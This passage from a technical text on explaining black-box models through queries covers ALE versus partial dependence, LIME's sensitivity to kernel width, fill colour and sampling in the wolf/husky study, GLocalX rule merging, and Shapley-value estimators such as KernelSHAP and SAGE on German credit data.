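To find the partial dependence at 30 °C, the outsider sets the temperature to 30 °C on all 731 days, including the 62 in January. The forest was trained on no January days that hot, yet its predictions for them count as much in the average as its predictions for July. Such unrealistic inputs arise whenever someone varies one of two correlated features and leaves the other alone.

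Molnar's chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* constructs a model to show how correlated features can distort a partial dependence curve. The model returns *x*₁ + *x*₂, except when *x*₁ is above 0.7 and *x*₂ is below 0.3, where it returns 2. In the data the two features rise and fall together, so no real input meets that condition. Suppose that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Just below *x*₁ = 0.7, the partial dependence is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Just above it, the 30% of altered inputs with *x*₂ below 0.3 get an output of 2 instead of a sum that averages 0.85, so the curve jumps by 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.345. An outsider would report a threshold at 0.7 that affects no real input.

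The curve is technically correct, since the model returns 2 for those inputs. Whether that matters depends on what inputs the model will receive. A tester who expects unusual or forged applications may want to know what the model returns for them. Molnar advises including such inputs deliberately, rather than as a side effect of the method.

### Accumulated local effects

Averaging the predictions only for days that were actually close to 30 °C avoids hot days in January, but it mixes the effect of temperature with the effects of everything that accompanies hot weather. Molnar gives the example of a house-price model that uses the number of rooms and ignores the living area. Its average prediction would still be higher for larger houses because they have more rooms, so living area would appear to matter.

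*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) solve both problems by measuring small changes to real inputs. The outsider divides the temperature range into intervals that contain equal numbers of days. For each day, the outsider queries the model at the upper and lower limits of that day's own interval, keeps everything else as recorded, and subtracts one prediction from the other. The next step is to average these differences within each interval, then add up the averages from the coldest interval to the one of interest. Subtracting a constant *c* makes the curve average zero over all days. With *z*ₖ as the upper limit of interval *k*, *n*ₖ as the number of days in it, and *K*(*v*) as the interval containing *v*, the formula is

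ALEⱼ(*v*) = Σₖ₌₁ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾ (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ ᵢₙ ₖ [*f*(*z*ₖ, *x*₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *x*₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)] − *c*.

Suppose the average differences are +1,500 rentals in the cold interval, +900 in the mild one and −300 in the hot one. The running totals are 1,500, 2,400 and 2,100, which average 2,000. Subtracting that average from each total gives the curve, which is −500 for cold days, +400 for mild days and +100 for hot days. A January day contributes to the hot interval only if it was hot. In Molnar's constructed example, the ALE curve is a straight line with no jump at 0.7.

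The method also takes only 2*n* queries, regardless of the number of intervals. For the 731 days, that is 1,462 queries, a tenth of the number partial dependence needed with 20 temperatures.

However, an ALE curve is harder to interpret. Its left end comes from cold days and its right end from hot ones, so it does not predict what would happen if a single January day warmed from 0 to 30 °C. The curve becomes jagged with too many intervals and loses real detail with too few. Heiß and colleagues found ALE particularly sensitive to the size of the background sample. ALE can also hide opposite effects because it averages within each interval. The score of 0.090 for "working day", for example, came from an ALE curve.

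ALE also relies on small changes, which a yes/no feature doesn't allow. If nobody with high debt has a guarantor, adding one to a high-debt application makes it unrealistic, whichever method the outsider uses.

In Molnar's experience, ALE and partial dependence curves often look similar even when features are correlated. The chapter recommends the simpler partial dependence curve when they agree, and ALE when correlated features make them differ. Computing both is practical for an outsider, since ALE adds so few queries.

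### Importance when features are correlated

Shuffling also creates hot days in January. To test the consequences, Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 examples, with two almost identical features that mattered about equally. In the most extreme case, permutation importance gave one feature a score of 0.20 and the other 0.93. The most extreme pair of ALE-based scores was 0.20 and 0.38. Some of this variation may be real, because a network trained on two almost identical features can rely more on either one.

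A tester can avoid most unrealistic inputs by shuffling temperatures only among days in the same month, but this changes what the score measures. Suppose a model is linear, β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂, and both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Shuffling *X*₁ among all inputs produces a mean squared change in the output of 2β₁². Shuffling it only among inputs with the same *X*₂ reduces this to 2β₁²(1 − ρ²). When ρ = 0.9, the score is 81% lower, even though β₁ is the same.

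Zhu and Apley's method uses the individual differences that ALE would average. It links one difference from each interval into a chain, producing many curves instead of one, and uses the variance of the whole collection as the importance score. Curves that slope in opposite directions have a large variance even if their average is flat, which is why "working day" scored 0.561. The method needs only background data and the model's outputs. For the hourly records, it takes 34,666 queries per feature, while 50 rounds of shuffling would take about 867,000.

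Linking the differences in order of size exaggerates the importance of features in jagged models such as random forests. In one test, a feature that was not used to generate the data scored 0.213. Linking differences from similar inputs instead reduced its score to 0.041.

Correlated features can also share importance, so that each seems minor. Suppose again that in the example lender's records, everyone with low debt has a guarantor, nobody with high debt does, and half of each group has a high income. Shuffling either debt or guarantor alone changes 1/8 of decisions, while shuffling income changes 1/4, so income seems twice as important as either. But if the outsider shuffles debt and guarantor together, keeping each applicant's pair of values intact, 1/4 of decisions change, the same share as for income. Shuffling them together also produces only combinations of debt and guarantor that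 occur in the records.

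## A wolf and husky classifier explained one photograph at a time

Partial dependence and shuffling need features that mean the same thing in every input, as temperature does. A pixel in the bottom left corner, however, may show snow in one photograph and a paw in another. Ribeiro and colleagues instead used their local method, LIME, to explain an image classifier one photograph at a time. They deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people recognise a bad model.

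### Twenty-seven students and a snow detector

A classifier was trained on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. The photographs were chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the regions behind each prediction, and answered again.

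| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group of students looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. At least one student recognised the flaw and still trusted the classifier, since three students trusted it at the end and only two failed to name snow.

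The explanations highlight a region of the photograph, and the students called it "snow". The classifier also reacted to light backgrounds, so it may have been responding to brightness rather than snow. An outsider could test this by submitting a photograph of a husky on pale sand.

### How LIME explains a photograph

1. A segmentation program cuts the photograph into *superpixels*, which are connected regions of similar colour.
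2. LIME makes new pictures by switching off random regions, which means painting them over. Ribeiro and colleagues painted them grey.
3. It queries the model on each new picture.
4. It gives each picture a weight, which is larger the closer the picture is to the original.
5. It fits a linear surrogate that predicts the model's score from which regions are on, using only a few regions.

The LIME software makes 1,000 pictures per explanation by default, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). At the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, one explanation costs 50 cents.

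Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² and π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

*x* is the original photograph, *z* is an altered one, and *z*′ marks each region of *z* as 1 (on) or 0 (off). *D* is a distance, and σ, the *kernel width*, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω rules out surrogates that use more than *K* regions. In practice, LIME selects *K* regions with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, then fits those regions' coefficients by least squares.

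Suppose a photograph of a husky has three regions: snow on the left, snow on the right, and the dog. Suppose also that a classifier gives a wolf score of 0.9 if any snow is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Let *D*² be the number of regions switched off, and let σ be about 1.2, so that switching off each region halves the weight.

| Regions switched off | Wolf score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1 |
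| Dog | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Left snow | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Right snow | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Left snow and dog | 0.9 | 1/4 |
| Right snow and dog | 0.9 | 1/4 |
| Left and right snow | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1/8 |

With these weights, a region's coefficient is simply the weighted average score when it is on minus the weighted average when it is off. When the left snow is on, the score is always 0.9. When it is off, the average is (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1)/1.125 = 0.633. The coefficient is therefore 0.267, and the right snow gets the same. The dog gets 0, so with *K* = 2 the surrogate is

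*g* = 0.456 + 0.267 × (left snow) + 0.267 × (right snow).

The explanation correctly identifies that the snow matters and the dog doesn't. But the surrogate's score falls from 0.99 for the original photograph to 0.72 when the left patch of snow is removed, while the classifier's score is 0.9 in both cases. Because the surrogate adds a separate contribution for each patch, it can't capture the fact that either one is enough for the classifier to give 0.9.

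More queries would not help, because the fit already includes every possible picture. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that the tabular version of LIME generally has an error at the original input too, even when the model is linear. In tests on four datasets, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME had a larger error with 100,000 samples than two methods that constrain the surrogate had with 100.

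Another fix is to use a more flexible surrogate. A decision tree with two tests would reproduce all eight scores in the example, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) takes a tree-based approach. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear surrogate reduced the error by 64.8% on average compared with LIME. However, such a surrogate may no longer give one number per region.

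### How near is near?

The kernel width can determine whether snow appears in the explanation. If σ is so large that all eight pictures count equally, each patch of snow gets a coefficient of 0.4. If σ is small enough that each region switched off cuts a picture's weight to a tenth, the coefficient is 0.07. It approaches zero as σ shrinks further, because the pictures closest to the original photograph are missing at most one patch, and removing one patch doesn't change the classifier's output.

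Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar effect in a model that depends equally on two of its ten features, 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂. LIME for tabular data divides each feature's range into four bins and records only whether a new value falls into the same bin as the original. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave *x*₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and *x*₂ one of about −4.1. With a kernel width of 0.53, *x*₂ disappeared from the explanation.

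Their analysis also shows that, for linear models, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own slope for that feature, and that features the model ignores get a coefficient close to zero if there are enough samples. However, the factor of proportionality varies between features and with the width, so they advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient. They found no principled way to choose the width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a follow-up by Garreau and von Luxburg, shows that LIME can also mislead for models that divide the inputs into blocks, as decision trees do.

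The default width for tabular data is ¾√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* describes this as too large to be truly local. An outsider can at least repeat the fit with several widths without new queries, because only the weights change.

### White snow painted white

The replacement colour matters too. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out LIME's coefficients for a linear image model, which multiplies the brightness *x*ᵤ of each pixel *u* by a number λᵤ and adds up the results. If *r*ᵤ is the brightness that replaces *x*ᵤ when a region is off, the coefficient of region *j* is

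βⱼ = Σᵤ ᵢₙ ⱼ λᵤ (*x*ᵤ − *r*ᵤ).

Suppose a patch of snow has 100 pixels of brightness 0.95, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and λ is 0.01 for each. If LIME replaces the patch with mid-grey (0.5), the patch's coefficient is 100 × 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.45. If it uses black, the coefficient is 0.95. By default, the software fills the patch with the patch's own average colour, which leaves the snow unchanged and gives a coefficient of 0. With that setting, LIME could miss the flaw that the students found.

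No single fill colour is reliable. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight ways of choosing the colour on a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid", and none of them made the band-aid the most important region. Their own method, LILI, did. It uses an inpainting program to fill gaps with plausible scenery, which produces fewer unrealistic inputs.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) had already proposed this repair with an older inpainting program. Lindl and colleagues found that, by a standard measure, the older program's pictures were less realistic than those with plain colours. Inpainting can also restore what was removed. In one photograph, traces of three rose hips remained around the edge of the gap, and the program painted the rose hips back in. Widening the gap by eight pixels prevented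 this.

The coefficients also depend on how the program divides the picture into regions. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a classifier that detects a shape only when all of it is visible. If the shape lies in one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1. If it is spread over *p* regions and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1), or 1/8 for four regions.

### Why two runs disagree

The photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used had about 60 regions on average. Sixty regions allow more than 10^18 combinations of on and off, and LIME draws 1,000 of them at random. Another run draws different combinations and so produces different coefficients. *Green LIME* (2025), which replaces random sampling with designed experiments, calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME.

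The instability can persist with thousands of samples. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained one photograph twice with 16,384 samples each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists) below 0.4. For two lists of ten regions, that would mean at most five in common. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) found that 5,000 samples gave unstable explanations for a model that reads pathology reports. It found that repeatable explanations took about 50,000 samples, or $25 per report at the 2016 price.

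Tan, Tian and Li attribute the problem to tiny sample weights. With 20 regions and a width of 0.25, their formula assigns a weight of around 10^−70 to a picture with half its regions off. Only about one random picture in 50,000 has fewer than two regions off, so even 16,384 samples usually include none. The regularisation term, which pulls the fit's coefficients towards zero, then dominates the result.

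They fix this by sampling pictures close to the original from the start. LIME normally switches each region off half the time and then gives distant pictures less weight. They instead keep each region on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 2/3 in the three-region example, and weight all pictures equally. The coefficients approach the same values with far fewer queries.

This diagnosis depends on how the software measures distance. Tan, Tian and Li count the regions that are turned off, but Garreau and Mardaoui say the default for images is cosine distance. Their formula gives a picture with half its regions off a weight of about 0.50, so tiny weights cannot explain instability under that default. KernelSHAP, a related method that divides an output among features, also fits a linear surrogate but uses different weights.

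An outsider can measure instability by running LIME several times. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) checks whether the coefficients of two features are far enough apart across runs to rank them reliably. But stable explanations can still be wrong. If LIME replaces white snow with white, the snow will get a coefficient near zero in every run, even if the classifier relies on it.

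Fixing one problem with LIME can worsen another. For example, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, notes that making explanations more local can make them slower to compute.

### Choosing which photographs to explain

The students worked out a rule for the whole classifier from ten explained photographs, which included both kinds of mistake. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model does not know which inputs will be as informative. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed *submodular pick*, which explains a collection of inputs and then selects a few for a person to read.

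It first scores each feature *j* by *I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*w*ᵢⱼ|), where *w*ᵢⱼ is the feature's coefficient in the explanation of input *i*. Then it repeatedly adds the input whose explanation includes the highest total score from features not yet covered. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

The method suits text, where the same word occurs in many documents. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to match regions across photographs, so suppose an outsider has labelled them by hand and recorded which ones have a coefficient of 1:

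| Photograph | Snow | Ears | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are √3 = 1.73 for snow, √2 = 1.41 for ears and 1 for the collar. Photographs A and B each cover a total of 3.15. Once A is chosen, D adds 1 while B and C add nothing, so the outsider reads A and D. A random pair would include D only half the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on people, using two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was 94.0% accurate on posts from the same source but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages, because it relied on clues such as email headers. The other was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the new pages. People saw explanations of six posts and were much better at identifying which classifier would do well on new pages when submodular pick chose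 the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

Coverage ignores the direction of an effect. If a collar counts towards "husky" in one photograph and towards "wolf" in another, either explanation is enough to cover the collar, so the reader may see only one of the two effects.

The selection can also only choose from the photographs supplied. Suppose the classifier has a second rule, answering "husky" whenever a person is in the picture. If one picture in a hundred shows a person, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 random photographs will. In that case, explaining all 60 would take 60,000 queries, or $30 at the 2016 price, and reveal nothing about the rule.

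### Merging local rules into one set

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) combines local explanations instead of selecting among them. It first uses LORE, a local method whose surrogate is a decision tree, to get a rule for each of many records. It then repeatedly merges the sets of rules that apply to the most similar groups of records.

When two rules give the same label, GLocalX loosens their conditions. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". When the labels differ, it narrows the less faithful rule to reduce the overlap. It keeps a merge only if the merge does not worsen a score based on fidelity and brevity. At the end, it discards the least faithful rules.

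Setzu and colleagues tested the merged rules on held-out records. The table compares the merged rules with a decision tree trained on the model's outputs and with all the local rules used together.

| Data and model | GLocalX | Decision tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 91.2% (5 rules) | 91.7% (1,068 rules) | 88.0% (6,838 rules) |
| COMPAS records, neural network | 75.9% (3 rules) | 78.9% (1,014 rules) | 62.7% (1,515 rules) |
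| COMPAS records, random forest | 87.0% (6 rules) | 90.6% (452 rules) | 65.8% (1,515 rules) |
| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2 rules) | 83.0% (76 rules) | 76.6% (210 rules) |

Merging the rules gave higher fidelity than collecting them, and far shorter explanations than the full trees. Its advantage over a small tree is less clear. For the random forest on the COMPAS records, a tree limited to four levels reached 88.6% fidelity with 30 rules. GLocalX also worked without real records. When Setzu and colleagues gave it artificial ones drawn from an estimate of the feature distribution, fidelity fell by at most about three percentage points.

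Loosening rules can reverse decisions that the local rules got right. In an example from Setzu and colleagues, one local rule approves loans of more than 8,000 for managers aged 20 or over. The merged rule covers only ages 20 to 25 and amounts up to 10,000, so a 45-year-old manager who asks for 12,000 now falls under "deny anyone aged 40 or over". The score should rule out merges that lower fidelity too much, but a merge that gets only a few records wrong may still pass.

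The six printed rules for the COMPAS forest may have their labels reversed. They predict that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will *not* reoffend, but an accompanying table gives an average of 9.9 prior offences for the group that the rules predict will reoffend and 2.8 for the other group. An outsider with query access could check the labels by submitting a few records of such men.

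GLocalX handles only tabular data, and Setzu and colleagues leave images to future work. When none of its rules cover a record, GLocalX assigns a default label based on the majority. If a lender's model had a special rule for applicants over 90 and nobody had explained such a case, the merged rules would still accept or refuse these applicants. Fidelity measured on records without anyone over 90 would not show whether those answers matched the model's.

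## A credit decision divided among the applicant's attributes

LIME's surrogate scored the original husky photograph 0.99, but the classifier scored it 0.9. *Shapley values* avoid this kind of mismatch by dividing one output among the parts of the input so that the shares add up exactly to the difference between that output and the model's average output.

Researchers often test explanation methods on the German credit data. The data list 20 attributes for each of 1,000 loan applicants, such as the state of the checking account, the length of the loan, credit history and age, and label each applicant a good or bad credit risk. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trained a classifier on 800 of the applicants and measured how much it relied on each attribute. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023)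 explained single decisions of a random forest that classified 80% of new applicants correctly.

### Sharing out the output

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the profit of a joint venture among its participants. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to models under the name SHAP. The participants are now the features, and each group of features *S* has a value, which is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's own values and the tester redraws all the others from background data:

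*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)].

The empty group's value is the model's average output, and the full group's value is its output for this applicant. How much a feature adds to a group depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could join. For *d* features, this is

φᵢ = (1/*d*) Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*d* − 1, |*S*|),

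where the sum runs over all groups *S* that lack feature *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

No other division has all five of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group minus that of the empty group.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
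- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to every group in one model as in another, its share is at least as large there.
- Linearity: if one set of group values is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of the other shares.

The example lender's approved applicant has a high income, low debt and no guarantor. All eight kinds of applicant serve as background data.

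| Facts kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| High income | 3/4 |
| Low debt | 1/2 |
| No guarantor | 1/4 |
| High income, low debt | 1 |
| High income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| Low debt, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

Three facts can join in six orders. Income comes first in two of them and adds 3/8. In one order it follows debt alone and adds 1/2, and in another it follows the guarantor alone and adds 1/4. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 1/2. The average is

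(2 × 3/8 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 2 × 1/2)/6 = 5/12.

The same calculation gives 7/24 for low debt and −1/12 for the missing guarantor. The three shares add up to 5/8, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 3/8.

Adding a guarantor would change nothing for this applicant, who already qualifies. The guarantor's share is still negative, at −1/12, because some of the redrawn applicants have high income and high debt, and a guarantor matters for them. The Shapley value for one person's decision therefore also depends on how the model treats other people.

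The attributions therefore also depend on which people are in the background data. If it contains only high earners, the average output is 3/4, leaving 1/4 to divide. Income now gets 0, low debt gets 3/8 and the missing guarantor gets −1/8. Both answers are correct, but the first compares the applicant with everybody, while the second uses only people who earn as much.

### A million groups of attributes

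Twenty attributes form 2^20, or 1,048,576, groups. Covert and colleagues used 512 background applicants, and redrawing from all of them for every group would take up to 537 million queries. At the 2016 price, those queries would cost about $268,000 for one applicant. Someone who has the model on their own computer doesn't pay per query. *Verified SHAP* (2026) reports that an existing method computed exact values for a neural network on the paper's "German" dataset in 9 seconds.

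Outsiders have to estimate Shapley values by sampling. One way is to pick a background applicant and a random order of attributes, then replace that applicant's attributes one at a time, in that order, with those of the applicant under study. The average change in output from replacing an attribute, taken over many orders, approaches that attribute's Shapley value. One order takes 21 queries, so 1,000 orders cost $10.50.

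KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses regression instead. It samples groups, estimates the value of each, and fits a surrogate that adds one coefficient for every feature in the group. The weight of a group is

(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|)],

and the surrogate must match the values of the empty and full groups exactly. If the fit includes every group, the coefficients are the Shapley values. For the example lender, the six groups between empty and full all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12. With 20 attributes the weights are very unequal, and a group of one counts about 49,000 times as much as a group of ten. LIME's weights favour inputs close to the original, whereas these favour very small and very large groups alike.

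KernelSHAP originally came with no advice on how many samples to take. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. They found that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

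They also found a much cheaper way to sample, which is to pair every group with its complement, the group of all the other features. Pairs are efficient because Shapley values depend only on the difference in value between each group and its complement. Income's share in the lender example, for instance, is

1/3 × (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 3/8) = 5/12.

On the German credit data, KernelSHAP without pairs needed 13.7 times as many samples as with pairs to reach the same error.

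Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples mid-sized groups more often. It first picks a group size, with roughly equal chances for every size, and then a random group of that size, as *RelShap* (2026) explains. Regression MSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled group values. OddSHAP (2026) fits only the differences in value between groups and their complements, which allows a more detailed surrogate.

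All of these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each pair based on earlier answers. It keeps a statistical model that estimates the group values and the uncertainty in those estimates, then queries the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

Rundel and colleagues tested these estimators on a German credit classifier built with TabPFN-3, a large pretrained model for tables, and explained 30 applicants. They report squared errors relative to the squared size of the true values. The square roots are easier to read, and the table gives those:

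| Estimator | 256 groups | 1,024 groups | 4,096 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyOG | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| OddSHAP | 5.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| KernelSHAP, without pairs | 13% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Regression MSR | 15% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Random orders | 15% | 6.8% | 3.5% |

With 256 groups, ShapleyOG was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 2,048. Its advantage over OddSHAP disappeared on this dataset as the budget grew, but across 14 datasets combined it had the lowest error at every budget. Choosing the pairs takes extra computing time, which is worthwhile when each evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more.

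An outsider would probably need more queries than these figures. TabPFN-3 accepts missing values, so Rundel and colleagues could mark the left-out attributes as missing and get a group's value from a single query. A lender's application form probably requires every field, in which case the outsider has to average over background applicants instead. With 100 background applicants for each of the 256 groups, one explanation takes 25,600 queries and costs $12.80.

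Other papers also try to reduce the number of group evaluations. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to KernelSHAP's surrogate. *Adalina* (2026) proves that its estimator needs a number of group evaluations proportional to *d* for a given accuracy, while the comparable bound for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP grows as *d* log *d*.

Published SHAP values are often estimates too, even where the researchers had the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a study of how much such explanations vary, reduced the German credit data to 16 attributes and sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 possible groups of attributes, so the reference values it measured variation against were also approximate.

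### From single applicants to the whole model

The usual way to turn SHAP values into a global explanation is to compute them for many applicants and average their absolute values. Without taking absolute values, positive and negative shares would cancel. In the lender example, income's shares are positive for everyone with a high income and negative for everyone with a low one, and they average zero. The average absolute shares are 3/8 for income and 1/8 each for debt and guarantor. For income and debt, these equal the fractions of decisions that changed when that attribute was shuffled. Like shuffling, the average doesn't show whether an attribute pushes a decision toward approval or refusal.

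*SAGE*, the method that Covert and colleagues introduced, divides something else, namely the model's predictive performance. The value of a group is the reduction in error that its features bring:

*v*(*S*) = (error of the average prediction) − (error of the predictions that use only *S*).

The error measure for the credit classifier was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Shapley's formula divides *v* among the attributes, giving each one's contribution to accuracy.

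Like the error-based version of permutation importance, SAGE needs the true outcomes, which outsiders seldom have. *Shapley Effects*, an older global method, uses the model's own outputs instead, so it measures how well each group of features predicts those outputs. With squared error, it divides the variance of the outputs among the features. For the example lender, it assigns 69% to income and about 16% each to debt and guarantor.

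| Score | What it divides or summarises | Needs true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | One output, compared with the average output | No |
| Average absolute SHAP | The size of many SHAP values | No |
| Shapley Effects | Variation in the model's outputs | No |
| SAGE | The model's predictive performance | Yes |

The difference matters when a model relies on an attribute that doesn't help it predict. For the lender that favours people born in March, birth month gets a large average SHAP value but a SAGE value of about zero, or even below. That makes SAGE good at finding faults in data. When Covert and colleagues shifted every recorded month by one in a bank marketing dataset, the SAGE value for month dropped sharply.

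One test of SAGE on the credit data involved retraining the model on thousands of random groups of attributes and comparing each new model's performance with the total importance of its attributes. The correlation was 0.957 for SAGE, 0.957 for permutation importance, and 0.954 for a score that looks at each attribute alone, so SAGE had almost no advantage over the two simpler methods on this test. Scoring each attribute by removing it and retraining the model did much worse, at 0.262.

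SAGE is also expensive for someone who pays by the query. The error depends on an average prediction, so each step of each random order requires querying the model on many redrawn applicants. With 20 attributes and 512 background applicants, one order takes about 10,000 queries, or $5, and a stable result takes many orders. The alternative, explaining the error on each applicant separately and averaging the results, took Covert and colleagues 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

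Even with access to the model, the results can be hard to reproduce. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) followed the same procedure on a version of the credit data and obtained values different from those in the original analysis, probably because of sampling error. Switching to a performance measure that penalises risk made one negative value almost four times as large in magnitude.

A feature's global score is also not a reason to keep or drop it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's properties do not guarantee a good selection of features.

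### A postcode that the lender ignores

So far the tester has redrawn the left-out features without regard to the ones that stay. This *independent* redrawing can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a retired applicant aged 20. *Conditional* redrawing takes replacement values only from people who match the applicant on the features that stay. Researchers disagree about which method to use, and the choice can change the explanation completely.

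Suppose the example lender's form also asks for a postcode, which the software ignores. Everyone in one area has a high income and everyone in the other has a low one. The approved applicant's shares are then as follows:

| Fact | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.20 |
| Low debt | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| No guarantor | −0.08 | −0.09 |

Under conditional redrawing, keeping the postcode has the same effect as keeping the income, because each determines the other. By symmetry, the two get equal shares of the credit, even though the decision did not depend on the postcode.

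Critics such as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum see this as a reason to redraw independently, so that a feature the model ignores always gets zero credit. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional redrawing in principle. It keeps inputs plausible, and its predictions from a subset of the features are closer on average to the full model's output than those of any other method. It also connects SAGE to the information each feature carries about the outcome. In their experiments, however, they redrew independently because it is much easier, though they call the resulting unrealistic inputs undesirable.

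Giving a share to an input the software ignores, like the postcode earlier, can be useful when the question is about discrimination. A lender might have applicants' race on file but ignore it and rely on a postcode that closely tracks it. Independent redrawing gives race a share of zero, which is true of the software's rule but could mislead a regulator. Conditional redrawing gives race a share, which reveals the connection but does not show that the software reads the field. An outsider should redraw independently to learn which inputs the software uses, and has a reason to redraw conditionally to learn which personal facts a decision reflects.

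Conditional redrawing is also harder to do from the background data. Among 1,000 applicants, perhaps none shares ten particular attributes with the person under study, so the outsider has to model how the attributes vary together, and mistakes in that model cause errors in the explanation.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

A positive share is not a reliable reason to raise the feature, and a share near zero does not prove that the feature has no effect, though people often read shares in these ways. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. As an example, suppose four lenders score applicants by income band alone, with equal numbers of people in each band. With a single feature, the Shapley value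 is the output minus the average output.

| Lender | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Average | Shapley value in band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

An applicant in band 3 gets the same explanation from lenders A and B, but earning slightly more would raise the score at A and lower it at B. Lender C treats people in bands 2 to 4 exactly as A does, but its explanation has the opposite sign. At lender D, every step up in income raises the score, but income gets a share of zero.

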